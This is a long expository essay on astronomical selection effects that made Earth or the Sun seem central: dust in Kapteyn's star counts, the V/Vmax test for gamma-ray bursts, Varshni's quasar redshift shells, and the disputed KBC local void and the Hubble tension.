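In clear space, the two estimates should have agreed apart from scatter. Instead, for distant clusters, the distance estimated from brightness was systematically larger than the distance estimated from size. If a cluster is 2 kiloparsecs away and dust lets through 28 per cent of its light, for example, its brightness makes it seem 3.8 kiloparsecs away. An astronomer who accepted that distance would conclude from the cluster's angular size that it was nearly twice as wide as it is.

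The pattern persisted when Trumpler compared only clusters of nearly the same angular size, so errors in measuring large and small clusters did not explain it. He reasoned that either open clusters really are larger the further they are from the Sun, or some of their light is lost on the way. The first explanation would again give the Sun a special position, because clusters would be smallest near it. Trumpler chose the second and found that an extinction of 0.7 magnitudes per kiloparsec fitted the data well.

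Besides cluster sizes, he had evidence from the colours of stars. In eight of the more distant clusters, the stars were redder than their spectra implied, by about 0.31 magnitudes per kiloparsec. The reddening was uneven: two clusters between 800 and 1,000 parsecs away showed only 0.05 magnitudes, while one at 2,170 parsecs showed 0.71. The increase with distance agreed with the average of three earlier studies of nearer stars, including Kapteyn's from 1909. A layer of dust in the plane would also explain why globular clusters and spiral galaxies are hard to find there.

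### What dust does to an even field

Trumpler's figure lets us calculate to what extent extinction alone could produce a map like Kapteyn's. We can assume that stars are spread evenly along the plane and that an astronomer knows each star's luminosity but believes space is clear.

A star at a true distance of r kiloparsecs loses 0.7r magnitudes. Five magnitudes of dimming have the same effect on brightness as a tenfold increase in distance, so the astronomer places the star at

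R = r × 10^(0.14r).

A star at 1 kiloparsec seems to be at 1.38, and one at 3 kiloparsecs seems to be at 7.9. The error grows with distance, so the map stretches the space between distant stars more than between near ones. The same stars appear to occupy a larger volume, so their density seems lower.

To find out by how much, compare a thin shell of stars with the shell in which the astronomer places them. The first has a volume proportional to r²dr and the second to R²dR. Dividing one by the other gives the apparent density as a fraction of the true density:

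10^(−0.42r) / (1 + 0.322r).

Stars that are really 1 kiloparsec away appear to be at 1.4 kiloparsecs, where the astronomer calculates a density 29 per cent of the local value. Stars really 3 kiloparsecs away appear to be at 7.9 kiloparsecs, where the calculated density is 3 per cent. The true density is the same everywhere. The apparent density falls equally in all directions, so the Sun seems to be where stars are densest, as any other star would to an astronomer beside it.

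The table compares this imaginary field with the densities that Kapteyn published in 1922 for the plane of the Milky Way.

| Apparent distance (kiloparsecs) | True distance, with 0.7 magnitudes of extinction per kiloparsec | Apparent density of an even field | Kapteyn's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 52% | 63% |
| 1.01 | 0.78 | 37% | 40% |
| 1.51 | 1.07 | 26% | 25% |
| 2.82 | 1.65 | 13% | 10% |
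| 4.60 | 2.24 | 7% | 4% |
| 8.47 | 3.11 | 2.5% | 1% |

The two columns of densities are very similar out to about 3 kiloparsecs. On this reckoning, the outermost of Kapteyn's ellipsoids, which he placed almost 8.5 kiloparsecs away, was only about 3 kiloparsecs from the Sun. According to UNLV, dust blocks our view of the disc in visible light beyond roughly the same distance.

The match is only illustrative. Kapteyn did not know the luminosity of each star, and he got many of his distances from stellar motions, which dust does not alter. The dust is also patchy. Most importantly, the result is sensitive to the amount of extinction. Trumpler's figure of 0.7 magnitudes applies to blue-sensitive photographs. He gave 0.38 for visual brightness, the scale on which Kapteyn quoted his magnitudes. With 0.38, an even field would appear to have 43 per cent of its true density at 1.5 kiloparsecs, well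 above Kapteyn's 25 per cent. Extinction would then explain only part of the decline, and the rest would be a real thinning of the stars.

Trumpler's figure for the absorption of starlight was only a third of the 2.1 magnitudes that Halm had needed for an even distribution of stars. He therefore still expected the density of stars to fall with distance from the Sun, though more slowly than astronomers had believed. Halm's counts covered the whole sky, including directions out of the galactic plane, where the stars do thin out.

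Kapteyn's argument that the Sun had to be within 700 parsecs of the centre also fails once extinction is included. He had ruled out a distance of 1,500 parsecs because the average density would then rise with distance at first. But applying the formula above to his predicted densities for that case removes the rise. The density then seems to fall to 62 per cent of its local value at an apparent 0.6 kiloparsecs, 49 per cent at 1.4 and 35 per cent at 2.4. With the lower, visual figure for extinction, the predicted density is nearly constant if the Sun is 1,500 parsecs from the centre, and still falls steadily if it is 1,000 parsecs away. Kapteyn's check on whether the Sun was central therefore assumed that space was transparent, as did the map it was supposed to correct.

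Kapteyn got nearly the right answer at right angles to the plane, using the same data and methods. Van der Kruit fits Kapteyn's results there with a thickness parameter of 650 parsecs, compared with about 700 today. Light from that direction takes the shortest path through the dust, so comparing the two directions is close to a controlled test. The result supports the view that extinction caused much of the error in the plane.

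### The star streams

Van der Kruit argues that dust only partly explains Kapteyn's model of the Milky Way, because Kapteyn's mistaken reading of the star streams also supported it. Textbooks usually blame dust alone. Penn State, for instance, says that dust caused both Herschel and Kapteyn to get the Milky Way's size and shape wrong.

Kapteyn used his map of the stars to calculate the gravity of the whole system. In the plane, the stars' random motions were too small to balance gravity, so the system also had to rotate, at about 19.5 kilometres per second. Two groups rotating in opposite directions at that speed would pass each other at 39 kilometres per second, and the observed streams did so at about 40. The model also implied an average stellar mass of 1.4 to 2.2 times the Sun's, while studies of double stars gave 1.6 for each pair. With several independent figures in agreement, it is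 easy to understand why Kapteyn called the theory "probably correct in its main features".

Astronomers now accept that the stars' random motions are larger along one line than across it, and that there are no counter-rotating streams. The German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild had already proposed this explanation. Kapteyn knew of it but rejected it because the two streams seemed to contain different mixtures of star types. Arthur Eddington, who had helped to confirm the streams, also preferred Kapteyn's interpretation at the time.

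The misreading affected the direction of the centre as well as its distance. Stars on circular orbits move at right angles to the direction of the centre, so Kapteyn looked for the centre at right angles to the streams. But the streams run roughly along the line to the real centre, so his answer was off by about 90 degrees.

The two errors supported each other. Van der Kruit argues that if Kapteyn had allowed for extinction, he would have found the stars thinning out much more gradually and any centre further away. A rotation of only 20 kilometres per second would have been hard to reconcile with such a large system. The agreement between 39 and 40 kilometres per second, one of the main reasons to trust the map, would have disappeared.

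Kapteyn proposed a test that could have exposed the problem. He suggested counting stars separately in the two opposite directions at right angles to the streams. If his theory was right, star density should at first rise towards his proposed centre and fall in the opposite direction. An even layer of dust would not hide this difference, because it would dim stars equally in both directions. Both directions are roughly at right angles to the line to the real centre, so the counts would probably have shown no such difference, unless thicker dust on one side had happened to produce one.

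## Gamma-ray bursts and quasars that seemed to surround the Earth

Gamma-ray bursts are brief flashes of very energetic radiation that arrive about once a day from unpredictable directions. In 1991, astronomers found that the Earth appeared to be at the centre of them. Dust had helped to put the Sun near the middle of Kapteyn's model, but it could not explain this finding, because gamma rays pass through dust almost freely. American satellites watching for secret nuclear tests had discovered the bursts, and for more than two decades nobody knew how far away they were. *High-Redshift Absorption Lines Show Convincingly that Gamma-Ray Bursters Are Very Far Away* (Physics Today, 1997) put the uncertainty in their distance at five orders of magnitude, and so the uncertainty in their luminosity at ten.

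Before 1991 most astronomers thought that gamma-ray bursts came from neutron stars, the collapsed remains of massive stars, in the disc of the Milky Way. The known bursts came evenly from all directions, but this was consistent with sources in the nearby part of the disc, since the nearest stars are also spread evenly across the sky. A more sensitive detector would see further through the disc, so the faint bursts it found should crowd towards the band of the Milky Way. NASA's Compton observatory carried such a detector, the Burst and Transient Source Experiment (BATSE). *How Far Away Are Gamma-Ray Bursters?*, by the Princeton astronomer Paczyński, describes the conference in September 1991 where BATSE's first results appeared. The faint bursts also came evenly from all directions, and there were fewer of them than there would be if bursts were spread evenly through space.

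### Counting bursts without knowing their distances

As with stars, if sources fill ordinary space evenly, the number that look brighter than a flux F is proportional to F^(−3/2), whatever their mixture of luminosities. A detector that can register bursts a quarter as bright can detect them twice as far away and should find eight times as many.

Over 13 years, a detector on the Pioneer Venus Orbiter recorded more than 200 strong bursts. The number of bursts above a given brightness followed a power law with an exponent of −1.4, close to the expected −1.5. BATSE was roughly 30 times as sensitive, and the exponent for its bursts was about −0.8. With that exponent, detecting bursts four times fainter only triples the total number.

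A detector can also lose faint bursts when its background noise rises, which would flatten the counts even if the sources were evenly spread. The V/Vmax test avoids this problem by treating each burst separately. Suppose a burst has a peak flux P, and the faintest peak that the detector could have registered at that moment is P_lim. If the source is at distance r, the detector could still have registered it at r_max = r√(P/P_lim). The sphere that reaches out to the source, as a fraction of the sphere in which the detector could have registered it, has a volume of

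V/Vmax = (r/r_max)³ = (P/P_lim)^(−3/2).

The unknown distance r cancels. A burst four times as bright as the limit, for example, has a V/Vmax of 1/8, wherever it is.

If the sources are evenly spread, each is equally likely to be at any point in its own larger sphere, so V/Vmax is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. Schmidt and Higdon, in *A Statistical Analysis of Gamma-Ray Bursts Detected by the Konus Experiment*, give the standard error of this average for n bursts as 1/√(12n), which is 0.012 for 601 bursts.

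*V / Vmax, Count and Peak Flux Distributions* reports an average V/Vmax of 0.328 ± 0.012 for BATSE's first 601 bursts, which is 14 standard errors below 0.5. A later analysis, *Gamma-Ray Bursts Detected From BATSE DISCLA Data*, artificially dimmed each recorded burst until the search program no longer found it, and got 0.334 ± 0.008. Random errors in brightness can't explain the shortfall, because they raise the average. Schmidt (2009), in *Gamma-Ray Burst Luminosity Functions Based On a Newly Discovered Correlation*, estimated this effect at only 0.002 for a sample of BATSE bursts.

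### Why a short detection range was not the answer

A walker in fog sees trees evenly on all sides because the fog hides the edge of the forest. BATSE could have seen gamma-ray bursts evenly across the sky for the same reason, if it could detect them only a short way into the disc of the Milky Way. But sources within that short range would also be evenly spread in depth, so V/Vmax would average 0.5.

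An earlier detector, Konus, may well have been in that position. Schmidt and Higdon found an average of 0.46 ± 0.03 for 123 of its bursts, which is consistent with 0.5, and concluded that the result did not indicate how far away the bursts were. Briggs, Paciesas and colleagues (1996) point out in *BATSE Observations of the Large-Scale Isotropy of Gamma-Ray Bursts* that BATSE's much lower figure ruled the explanation out. The test already allows for the detection limit, so either the sources thinned out with distance or something dimmed them by more than the inverse-square law.

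| Where the sources might be | Directions | Average V/Vmax |
|---|---|---|
| In the galactic disc, seen to a short distance | Even | 0.5 |
| In the galactic disc, seen past its edge | Crowded towards the Milky Way | Below 0.5 |
| In a very large halo around the galaxy, seen past its edge | Nearly even | Below 0.5 |
| At cosmological distances | Even | Below 0.5 |
| BATSE's result | Even | 0.328 |

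The evidence that bursts were spread evenly across the sky was also strong. Briggs and colleagues tested 1,005 bursts, after correcting for the Earth, which blocked a third of BATSE's view and reduced its coverage near the celestial equator. If bursts are spread evenly, half should lie within 90 degrees of the galactic centre and half within 30 degrees of the galactic plane. They found no significant departure from an even spread, and their test would typically have detected one if half the bursts had been within 86 degrees of the centre or 28 degrees of the plane.

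### A Ptolemaic universe

The physicist Katz set out the dilemma in *The Ptolemaic Gamma-Ray Burst Universe*, soon after the first results. The even spread of bursts across the sky suggests that the Earth is nowhere special and the sources are distributed uniformly, but uniform sources would obey the −3/2 law, and the bursts did not. He concluded that the sources must fill a finite sphere with the Earth at its centre. That sphere could contain an unknown population around the Earth, or it could be a halo around the Milky Way or the observable part of the universe.

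Comets around the Sun were one proposed local source of the bursts. Paczyński objected that the galaxy's gravity distorts the distant comet cloud, and that this distortion would show in the directions of the bursts. The density of comets also varies with distance everywhere, whereas the strong bursts seemed to come from a region where the density of sources was constant.

The bursts' directions and brightnesses could reveal the shape of their distribution but not its size. In ordinary, static space, both would stay the same if every source were 10,000 times as far away and 100 million times as luminous. Galaxies a gigaparsec (a billion parsecs) away are about 10,000 times as distant as a halo 100 kiloparsecs away. To choose between these two possibilities, astronomers needed something of known size to compare with the distribution.

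The Sun is about 8 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre, so if the bursts came from a halo centred on the galaxy, we should see slightly more of them in the direction of the centre. If bursts are spread evenly across the sky, cos θ averages zero, where θ is the angle between a burst and the galactic centre. Katz showed that for an observer a short distance *a* from the centre of an evenly filled sphere of radius *R*, the average is approximately *a*/*R*. He took *a* as 8.5 kiloparsecs. BATSE's early data put the average below 0.22 with a margin of three standard errors, so *R* had to be more than 39 kiloparsecs. With a margin of one standard error, the minimum was 106 kiloparsecs.

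More bursts tightened the constraint. For 1,005 bursts spread evenly over the sky, the average has a standard error of 1/√(3 × 1,005), or 0.018. An evenly filled halo would therefore need a radius of more than about 155 kiloparsecs to keep the expected signal below three standard errors.

Katz preferred the halo, and the Copernican principle is a weak objection to it, because observers live near stars and the galaxy's stars are concentrated in the middle of its halo. If an observer's position were instead random by volume in a halo with a radius of 106 kiloparsecs, the chance of being within 8.5 kiloparsecs of the centre would be about 1 in 2,000. The difficulty with the halo was explaining how it could have the right shape.

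### The debate of 1995

In April 1995, 75 years after Harlow Shapley and Heber Curtis debated the scale of the universe, Paczyński and the Chicago astrophysicist Donald Lamb debated the distance to the bursts (Michigan Tech, *The Distance Scale to Gamma-Ray Bursts Great Debate in 1995*).

Lamb defended the halo, and new measurements of neutron stars had recently strengthened his case. Astronomers had thought that these stars typically moved at 100 to 200 kilometres per second, partly because of a selection effect. Neutron stars form near the galactic plane, and the fast ones soon leave the region where radio telescopes can detect them, so samples of old neutron stars contain mostly slow ones. Lamb, Bulik and Coppi cite average sideways speeds of 345 kilometres per second for young neutron stars and 105 for old ones in *Galactic Models of Gamma-Ray Bursts*. After correcting for the selection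 effect and for underestimated distances, astronomers concluded that as many as half of neutron stars might exceed 800 kilometres per second, which is fast enough to escape the galaxy and form a vast halo.

Lamb and colleagues calculated the paths of such stars and found that the stars could produce both the even spread of bursts across the sky and the shortage of faint ones. A neutron star in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy 50 kiloparsecs away, had also produced a flash on 5 March 1979 whose opening spike resembled a gamma-ray burst. Nobody had seen a source at cosmological distances do that. Lamb (1995), in *The Distance Scale to Gamma-Ray Bursts*, conceded that the bursts' directions and brightnesses alone could not settle how far away they were, and relied on these similarities to known neutron stars.

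Paczyński answered that the halo's central region was harder to explain than its outer size. The strong bursts followed the −3/2 law, so their sources had to have a constant density throughout this region, which had to be at least 30 kiloparsecs in radius to hide the Sun's 8-kiloparsec offset from the galactic centre. No known population in the galaxy had this distribution. Neutron stars start out near the galactic centre and should be densest there.

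The halo's defenders could avoid this by assuming that the stars begin bursting late. A star moving at 1,000 kilometres per second covers about a kiloparsec in a million years, so a delay of 20 million years would let it travel up to 20 kiloparsecs before bursting. Bulik and Lamb, in *Constraints on the Galactic Corona Models of Gamma-Ray Bursts*, found that models with a delay at least that long could fit the data. Models without a delay could also fit if each star emitted its radiation in a narrow beam. Paczyński counted six such assumptions, including that only the fast neutron stars produce bursts, and thought that together they made the halo untenable.

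Sources at cosmological distances needed no such adjustments. The expansion of the universe stretches light, so each photon arrives with less energy and the photons arrive further apart. At a redshift of 1, when wavelengths have doubled, each effect halves the energy received per second. Together, these effects make a burst look four times fainter than the inverse-square law predicts from its present distance, ignoring the detector's limited energy range. Bursts from that distance also arrive half as often as they occur. Faint bursts are therefore scarce in every direction, and observers in other galaxies would find the same shortage around themselves because the expansion has no observable centre.

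A change in the population over time could have a similar effect. Looking further away means looking further into the past, and if there were few sources in the early universe, every observer would see them thin out with distance. Paczyński called this "a rather ugly possibility", because the faintest bursts might then be too close for astronomers to measure their redshift. He cited reports that faint bursts lasted longer and had less energetic radiation than bright ones, as expected from redshift, but other astronomers disputed these reports.

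He still had the stronger case. Distant galaxies and quasars were already known to have the required distribution, while the halo model had to be adjusted to produce it. He also proposed a test that did not depend on any theory of the bursts. If the Milky Way had a halo of sources, the Andromeda galaxy should have one too, and a detector ten times as sensitive as BATSE should find extra faint bursts in that direction. Lamb and colleagues agreed that an excess would prove the halo model, but said that finding none would be compelling evidence against it only if the detector were at least 50 times as sensitive.

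### The redshift that settled it

On 8 May 1997 the Italian-Dutch satellite BeppoSAX recorded a burst, and its X-ray camera located the burst precisely enough for ordinary telescopes to search the area. Bond (2025), in *Comments on early space controversies*, recalls photographing the spot on two successive nights with a small telescope in Arizona and finding a faint object whose brightness had changed.

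Astronomers from Caltech then took its spectrum with the Keck II telescope in Hawaii. Metzger, Djorgovski and colleagues (1997) reported in a telegram on 11 May that iron and magnesium had absorbed some of the light at a redshift of 0.835. The absorbing gas had to be in front of the source or around it, so the source's redshift was at least 0.835. If the source had been much further away, hydrogen clouds between galaxies would have left a dense series of lines in the spectrum. *Spectral constraints on the redshift of the optical counterpart* (1997) used the absence of these lines to set a maximum redshift of about 2.3. Even the minimum redshift put the burst billions of light years away.

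One redshift proved only that some bursts were that distant, but astronomers later measured many more. In 2009 Schmidt used redshifts for 84 of the 217 brighter bursts that the Swift satellite had detected in less than four years.

Once the distance scale was settled, the average V/Vmax became a rough guide to distance, because it falls further below 0.5 as the typical redshift increases. Schmidt found averages from about 0.45 for bursts with the least energetic radiation to about 0.30 for those with the most, and used them to estimate luminosities without redshifts. He had to assume how the rate of bursts had changed over cosmic history. When he assumed that it followed the rate of star formation, he predicted too few distant bursts, and he discovered the error only with the Swift redshifts. Even when astronomers know that sources are cosmological, they cannot use brightness alone to separate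 the effect of expansion from a change in the population.

### Varshni's 57 shells

Astronomers had redshifts for quasars, the extremely luminous centres of some distant galaxies, and the physicist Y. P. Varshni thought that these put the Earth at the centre. *The Red Shift Hypothesis for Quasars* (Varshni, 1976) reported 57 groups with nearly identical redshifts among 384 quasars with redshifts between 0.2 and 3.53. One group had four quasars with redshifts between 1.955 and 1.956. If redshift indicates distance, the members of each group are at nearly the same distance from the Earth. They were mostly in different parts of the sky, so they were not clusters, and Varshni concluded that they lay on 57 spherical shells around us.

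He calculated a probability for each group and multiplied the results, which gave odds of about 3 in 10⁸⁵ that the groups were due to chance. He did not want to accept that the Earth was central, and took the result as a reason to doubt that the redshifts were real. He favoured his own theory of quasar spectra, which did not need redshifts.

The astronomer C. B. Stephenson objected in 1977 that random redshifts would also form groups, and compared the number of groups with the number expected by chance. Varshni (1977), in *The Red-Shift Hypothesis for Quasars*, replied that Stephenson had made an arithmetical error and used redshift intervals that were too wide. But Varshni's corrected calculation predicted 56.8 groups of two or more by chance, almost exactly the 57 he had found.

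Multiplying the probabilities misled Varshni. The redshift range contains about 1,009 intervals of width 0.0033, the average width of his groups, and each has about a 5.6 per cent chance of containing at least two of the 384 quasars. The chance that 57 intervals chosen in advance would all do so is roughly 1 in 10⁷¹. But Varshni did not choose his intervals in advance, and about 57 of the 1,009 would be expected to contain at least two quasars by chance.

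He then relied on the larger groups, which were still more common than his calculation predicted. That calculation treats all redshifts up to 3.53 as equally likely, although every group on his list was below 2.18. Many searches at the time looked for unusually blue objects, a method that finds few quasars at higher redshifts. The last column of the table shows roughly what chance would produce if all 384 quasars were spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.18.

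| Quasars in the group | Groups found | Expected by chance, according to Varshni | Expected if all redshifts are below 2.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 57 | 56.8 | 81 |
| 3 or more | 25 | 12.1 | 26 |
| 4 or more | 9 | 2.0 | 7 |

The last column is only approximate because a few of the quasars had higher redshifts, but most of the excess in the larger groups disappears. There may be fewer pairs than expected because Varshni chose his groups partly by how similar their spectra were.

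Stephenson also suggested that if the groups were real, the universe might have produced quasars at certain epochs. Light from any one epoch reaches an observer from the same distance in every direction, so observers everywhere would see shells around themselves. Varshni called the idea contrived and no more aesthetically pleasing than putting the Earth at the centre. The idea does seem contrived when it requires 57 separate epochs, but it shows that even if the shells were real, the Earth would not have to be at the centre of the universe.

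### Peaks made by filters

Other astronomers had claimed that the number of quasars peaks at regularly spaced redshifts. Varshni distinguished his narrow groups from these peaks, but both would form shells around the Earth. A plausible cause of the peaks is the way astronomers find quasars.

A quasar emits much of its light at a few wavelengths, and redshift moves these bright lines to longer wavelengths. At a redshift of 1.955, the strongest line of hydrogen moves from 122 to 359 nanometres, and a strong line of carbon from 155 to 458. An astronomer who uses filters to pick out quasars by their colour will find more of them at redshifts where a bright line makes them easier to pick out than at other redshifts. The filters are the same whichever way the telescope points, so the surplus forms a complete shell around the Earth. *The Distribution of Redshifts in New Samples of Quasi-stellar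 Objects*, which tests for regular peaks in the redshifts, accepts that such peaks are doubtful in samples where the filters are about as wide as the gaps between the lines.

Larger samples mostly supported this explanation. According to *Large Scale Periodicity in Redshift Distribution*, Kjaergaard traced the early peaks to search methods in 1978, and in 2002 Hawkins and colleagues found no significant peaks among 1,647 uniformly selected quasars. *Absence of a Periodic Component in Quasar z-Distribution* (2010) reports that Tang and Zhang found no regular pattern in 22,497 quasars from the 2dF survey or 46,420 from the Sloan survey, but warned that selection effects might produce one in the Sloan data.

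In *Six Peaks Visible in the Redshift Distribution of 46,400 SDSS Quasars*, Bell and McDiarmid reported peaks where their own theory of quasar redshifts had predicted them. They acknowledged that a selection effect might be responsible, but thought it unlikely that a single one could explain both the peaks and the earlier evidence for their theory. *Unknown selection effect simulates redshift periodicity in quasar number counts* (2007) found that quasar counts peaked at several regular redshift intervals in a later Sloan release, and attributed this to an unidentified selection effect.

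These analyses did not test Varshni's groups directly, but such shells should be conspicuous in a sample this large. By his calculation, 40 per cent of quasars lay in groups covering only 5.6 per cent of the redshift range. In a sample of 46,420, each of the 57 shells would then hold about 330 quasars, compared with about 46 if quasars were evenly spread in redshift. Bell and McDiarmid looked for preferred redshifts in almost the same sample and reported only six peaks.

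## The dispute over a large void around the Milky Way

Some cosmologists think that the Milky Way really is near the centre of a region nearly two billion light years across with fewer galaxies than average. They propose this void mainly to explain the Hubble tension, a disagreement between two ways of estimating the universe's present expansion rate. Measurements of nearby galaxies put the rate at about 73.5 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, implies about 67.2 if the standard cosmological model is right. Banik, Desmond and colleagues (2026), in *The local void model for the Hubble and BAO tensions*, put this gap of about 9 per cent at more than seven standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

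### Why galaxies in a void recede faster

Gravity slows the expansion of the universe. In a region with less matter than average, expansion slows less, so galaxies move outwards faster than the general expansion would carry them. An observer near the middle sees this extra motion in every direction and measures too high an expansion rate.

Huterer and Wu (2023), in *Not empty enough*, give the size of the effect under standard gravity. If δ is the fractional difference between the region's density and the average, the expansion rate changes by the fraction

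ΔH/H ≈ −f·δ/3,

where f describes how fast differences in density are growing and is about 0.5 today. In a region 20 per cent emptier than average, δ is −0.2 and the expansion rate is about 3 per cent too high.

Astronomers call the proposed void the KBC void, after Keenan, Barger and Cowie, who described it in 2013. Its defenders estimate that it is about 20 per cent less dense than average out to about 300 megaparsecs, and that it raises the local expansion rate by 11 ± 2 per cent. That would explain the whole tension, but it is more than three times the effect the formula gives.

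The 11 per cent comes from galaxy counts. Within a given redshift, the KBC void appears 46 per cent less dense than average. The outflow exaggerates this deficit because it raises galaxies' redshifts, so a given redshift encloses a smaller volume. If the outflow multiplies redshifts by x, the volume shrinks by a factor of x³. The defenders' simple estimate assumes that the outflow has also stretched the void and thinned its contents by a factor of x³. The apparent density then falls by a factor of x⁶, and setting x⁶ equal to 1/0.54 gives x = 1.11. The true deficit would be 27 per cent on this estimate, and their more detailed model gives about 20 per cent.

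Under standard gravity, the same deficit in density would come with an outflow only about half as strong today. The defenders therefore also propose that gravity is stronger than general relativity predicts on scales above about 100 megaparsecs. Without this stronger gravity, a void like the KBC void would reduce the Hubble tension to about two standard errors, according to *Can cosmic voids ease the Hubble tension?* (Moretti, Frusciante and Verza, 2026). Removing the tension entirely would require a true deficit of 44 per cent.

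Huterer and Wu tested how much the measured expansion rate should vary from place to place in the standard model. They put 512 observers in separate parts of a simulated universe and gave each the same real supernova sample, rotated to about 3,000 orientations. The measured rates had a standard deviation of only 0.31 kilometres per second per megaparsec, about a twentieth of the gap. To close the gap, a void with a radius of about 170 megaparsecs would have to be 80 per cent less dense than average. This is more extreme than Moretti and colleagues' figure, partly because many of the supernovae lie beyond a void of that size.

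The defenders agree that the standard model cannot produce the void they propose. They put the conflict at six standard deviations and take it as a sign that the model is wrong.

### What the galaxy counts show

Near-infrared light is useful for mapping galaxies because dust blocks little of it and it follows the total mass of stars fairly closely. Keenan, Barger and Cowie found that the amount of this light per unit volume rises to around 1.5 times its local value beyond a redshift of about 0.07, or 300 megaparsecs. The figure of 46 per cent comes from infrared data covering 90 per cent of the sky. Other astronomers had suggested a local void as early as 1990, long before the Hubble tension, based on counts of galaxies in visible light.

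Other surveys give conflicting evidence on how deep the void is and whether it exists. Huterer and Wu cite an all-sky catalogue that shows no deficit out to about 170 megaparsecs. Wong and colleagues reported a deficit of 20 per cent in 2022, before any correction for outflow. Banik and colleagues reply that this survey stopped at a redshift of 0.08, where the density was still rising, so its cosmic average was too low. *How does a MOND cosmology fare on Gpc scales?* (2026) quantifies this argument. If the true average is 1.5 times what Wong and colleagues assumed, their local density falls from 0.8 times the average to 0.8/1.5, or 0.53, a deficit of 47 per cent.

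The reply is reasonable, but it shows how much the void's calculated depth depends on the density measured beyond it. At those distances, an all-sky survey detects only the most luminous galaxies, so astronomers have to estimate how many fainter ones it misses.

To avoid correcting the counts afterwards, Bansal, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, divided nearby space into cells and calculated how many galaxies of each apparent brightness and redshift three surveys should record in each cell. They then adjusted the densities until the predictions matched the data. They found no large, coherent underdensity out to a redshift of 0.065, or about 280 megaparsecs. Only the nearest shell, around 40 megaparsecs away, stood out, at about 25 per cent below the overall trend.

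This counts against the KBC void but is not decisive. The map ends just before the distance at which Keenan, Barger and Cowie saw the density level off. The model also lets the average galaxy population change smoothly with redshift. A broad void centred on us would also cause a smooth change, so the model could absorb part of the void's effect.

### Could a selection effect mimic the void?

A limited detection range cannot produce the KBC void. If astronomers fail to correct for the distant galaxies they miss, density seems to fall with distance, as it did on Kapteyn's map, but in the KBC void it rises. Banik and colleagues argue from this that the void is real, since selection effects normally favour nearby galaxies.

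The argument works only against uncorrected losses. Astronomers correct for missing galaxies, and they can correct too much. Suppose a survey detects galaxies that emit 60 per cent of the light at some distance, but the astronomers think the figure is 40 per cent. They divide the light they detect by 0.4 instead of 0.6 and get a density 1.5 times the true value. Even if galaxies were spread evenly through the universe, any observer who made this mistake would seem to be in a void.

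A common correction counts each galaxy as 1/Vmax, where Vmax is the volume in which the survey could have detected it. Bansal and colleagues point out that this assumes galaxies are evenly spread, which is what the dispute is about. The error could hide a real void or make one appear where there is none. Surveys can detect faint galaxies only nearby, so if we live in a void, astronomers using this correction will underestimate how common faint galaxies are overall. They will then add too few at large distances, and the void will look shallower than it is.

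Errors in measuring brightness are another possible cause. Measuring distant galaxies as 0.44 magnitudes too bright relative to nearby ones would produce the whole factor of 1.5. An error that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the deficit. Very close galaxies are especially hard to measure because they look large and can saturate the detector, and Bansal and colleagues left out the brightest ones.

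Galaxies also change with time. Light from a redshift of 0.1 set out about 1.3 billion years ago, so if galaxies were more luminous then, every observer would see the density of light rise with distance. But for this to explain the counts, galaxies would have had to change extremely fast since then and much more slowly over the several billion years before that. Wong and colleagues made this point about their own data, and it is a good reason to doubt that evolution fully explains the counts.

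A selection effect may also exaggerate the Hubble tension. Banik, Nájera and Desmond (2026), in *Constraints on the gravitational potential from DESI DR2 BAO*, note that the combined local estimate of 73.5 km/s/Mpc does not properly allow for one form of Malmquist bias. There is more space further out, so a galaxy with an uncertain distance is more likely to be further away than estimated than closer, and ignoring this makes the estimated expansion rate too high.

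### The defenders' case

The strongest argument for the void, in my view, is that the Hubble tension seems to be confined to the nearby universe, and a void would raise only the local expansion rate. Estimates that rely on more distant objects mostly agree with the rate inferred from the microwave background. One that combines the ages of galaxies with other distance measurements gives 68.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec. If some unknown process in the early universe had instead raised the expansion rate by 9 per cent throughout later history, the universe would be about 12.7 billion years old rather than 13.8 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the ages of the oldest stars.

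Defenders of the void also cite baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO). Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be about 147 megaparsecs apart, after allowing for expansion, and astronomers use this separation to measure distances. If a void increases redshifts, galaxies at a given redshift should be closer than expected, and the difference should be larger at lower redshifts.

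In 2025 Banik and Kalaitzidis compared 49 BAO measurements from 20 years of surveys with the standard model and with void models. Other researchers had fixed the details of the void models in 2020 without using any of these data. If a model is right, χ², a measure of misfit, should be close to the number of measurements. It was 93 for the standard model and between 55 and 57 for the void models. Evidence from the latest results of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a large galaxy survey in Arizona, favoured the void by a factor of about 200.

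These comparisons use only distances and redshifts, and a recent change in the expansion of the whole universe could produce the same pattern as a void. *Reconstructing a large-scale matter-density contrast profile* (2026) has the same limitation because it treats differences in expansion as differences in density. It combines supernovae with DESI distances and finds an inner region about as underdense as the KBC void, but its innermost region extends to a redshift of 0.15, about twice as far as the KBC void.

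Fast radio bursts might help decide between the two explanations. These brief signals from distant galaxies arrive later at low frequencies because of the electrons they pass through, so the delay indicates how much matter they have crossed. A void contains fewer electrons, so distances estimated from the delay would be too short. The void's defenders calculate that this should raise the measured expansion rate from 73.5 to about 76. One study found 76 to 77, but its uncertainty of almost 3 means the result fits either explanation.

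### Distances measured without redshift

A more direct test is to measure how far away galaxies are and whether they are moving outwards faster than expected. In *Testing the local supervoid solution to the Hubble tension*, Stiskalek, Desmond and colleagues (2025) did this for about 7,100 spiral galaxies. The team included Banik, who has defended the void hypothesis.

The study estimated distances using the Tully–Fisher relation, in which spiral galaxies that rotate faster are more luminous. The width of a line in a galaxy's spectrum shows how fast the galaxy rotates, and so how luminous it should be. Comparing that luminosity with the galaxy's apparent brightness gives its distance. Twelve galaxies with distances measured from pulsating stars set the distance scale. The analysis allowed for Malmquist bias and for the limits on which galaxies entered the catalogue.

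The researchers assumed that the universe as a whole expands at the rate implied by the microwave background, 67.4, and tried three shapes of void. For each shape, they used the data to estimate the void's size, our distance from its centre, its overall motion and the strength of the outflow.

| Shape of the void | Preferred size (megaparsecs) | Our distance from the centre (megaparsecs) | Local expansion rate it would produce |
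|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 | 5.5 ± 4 | 72.1 |
| Gaussian | 61 | 1.5 ± 3.6 | 70.4 |
| Maxwell–Boltzmann | 34 | 31.5 ± 3.6 | 70.2 |

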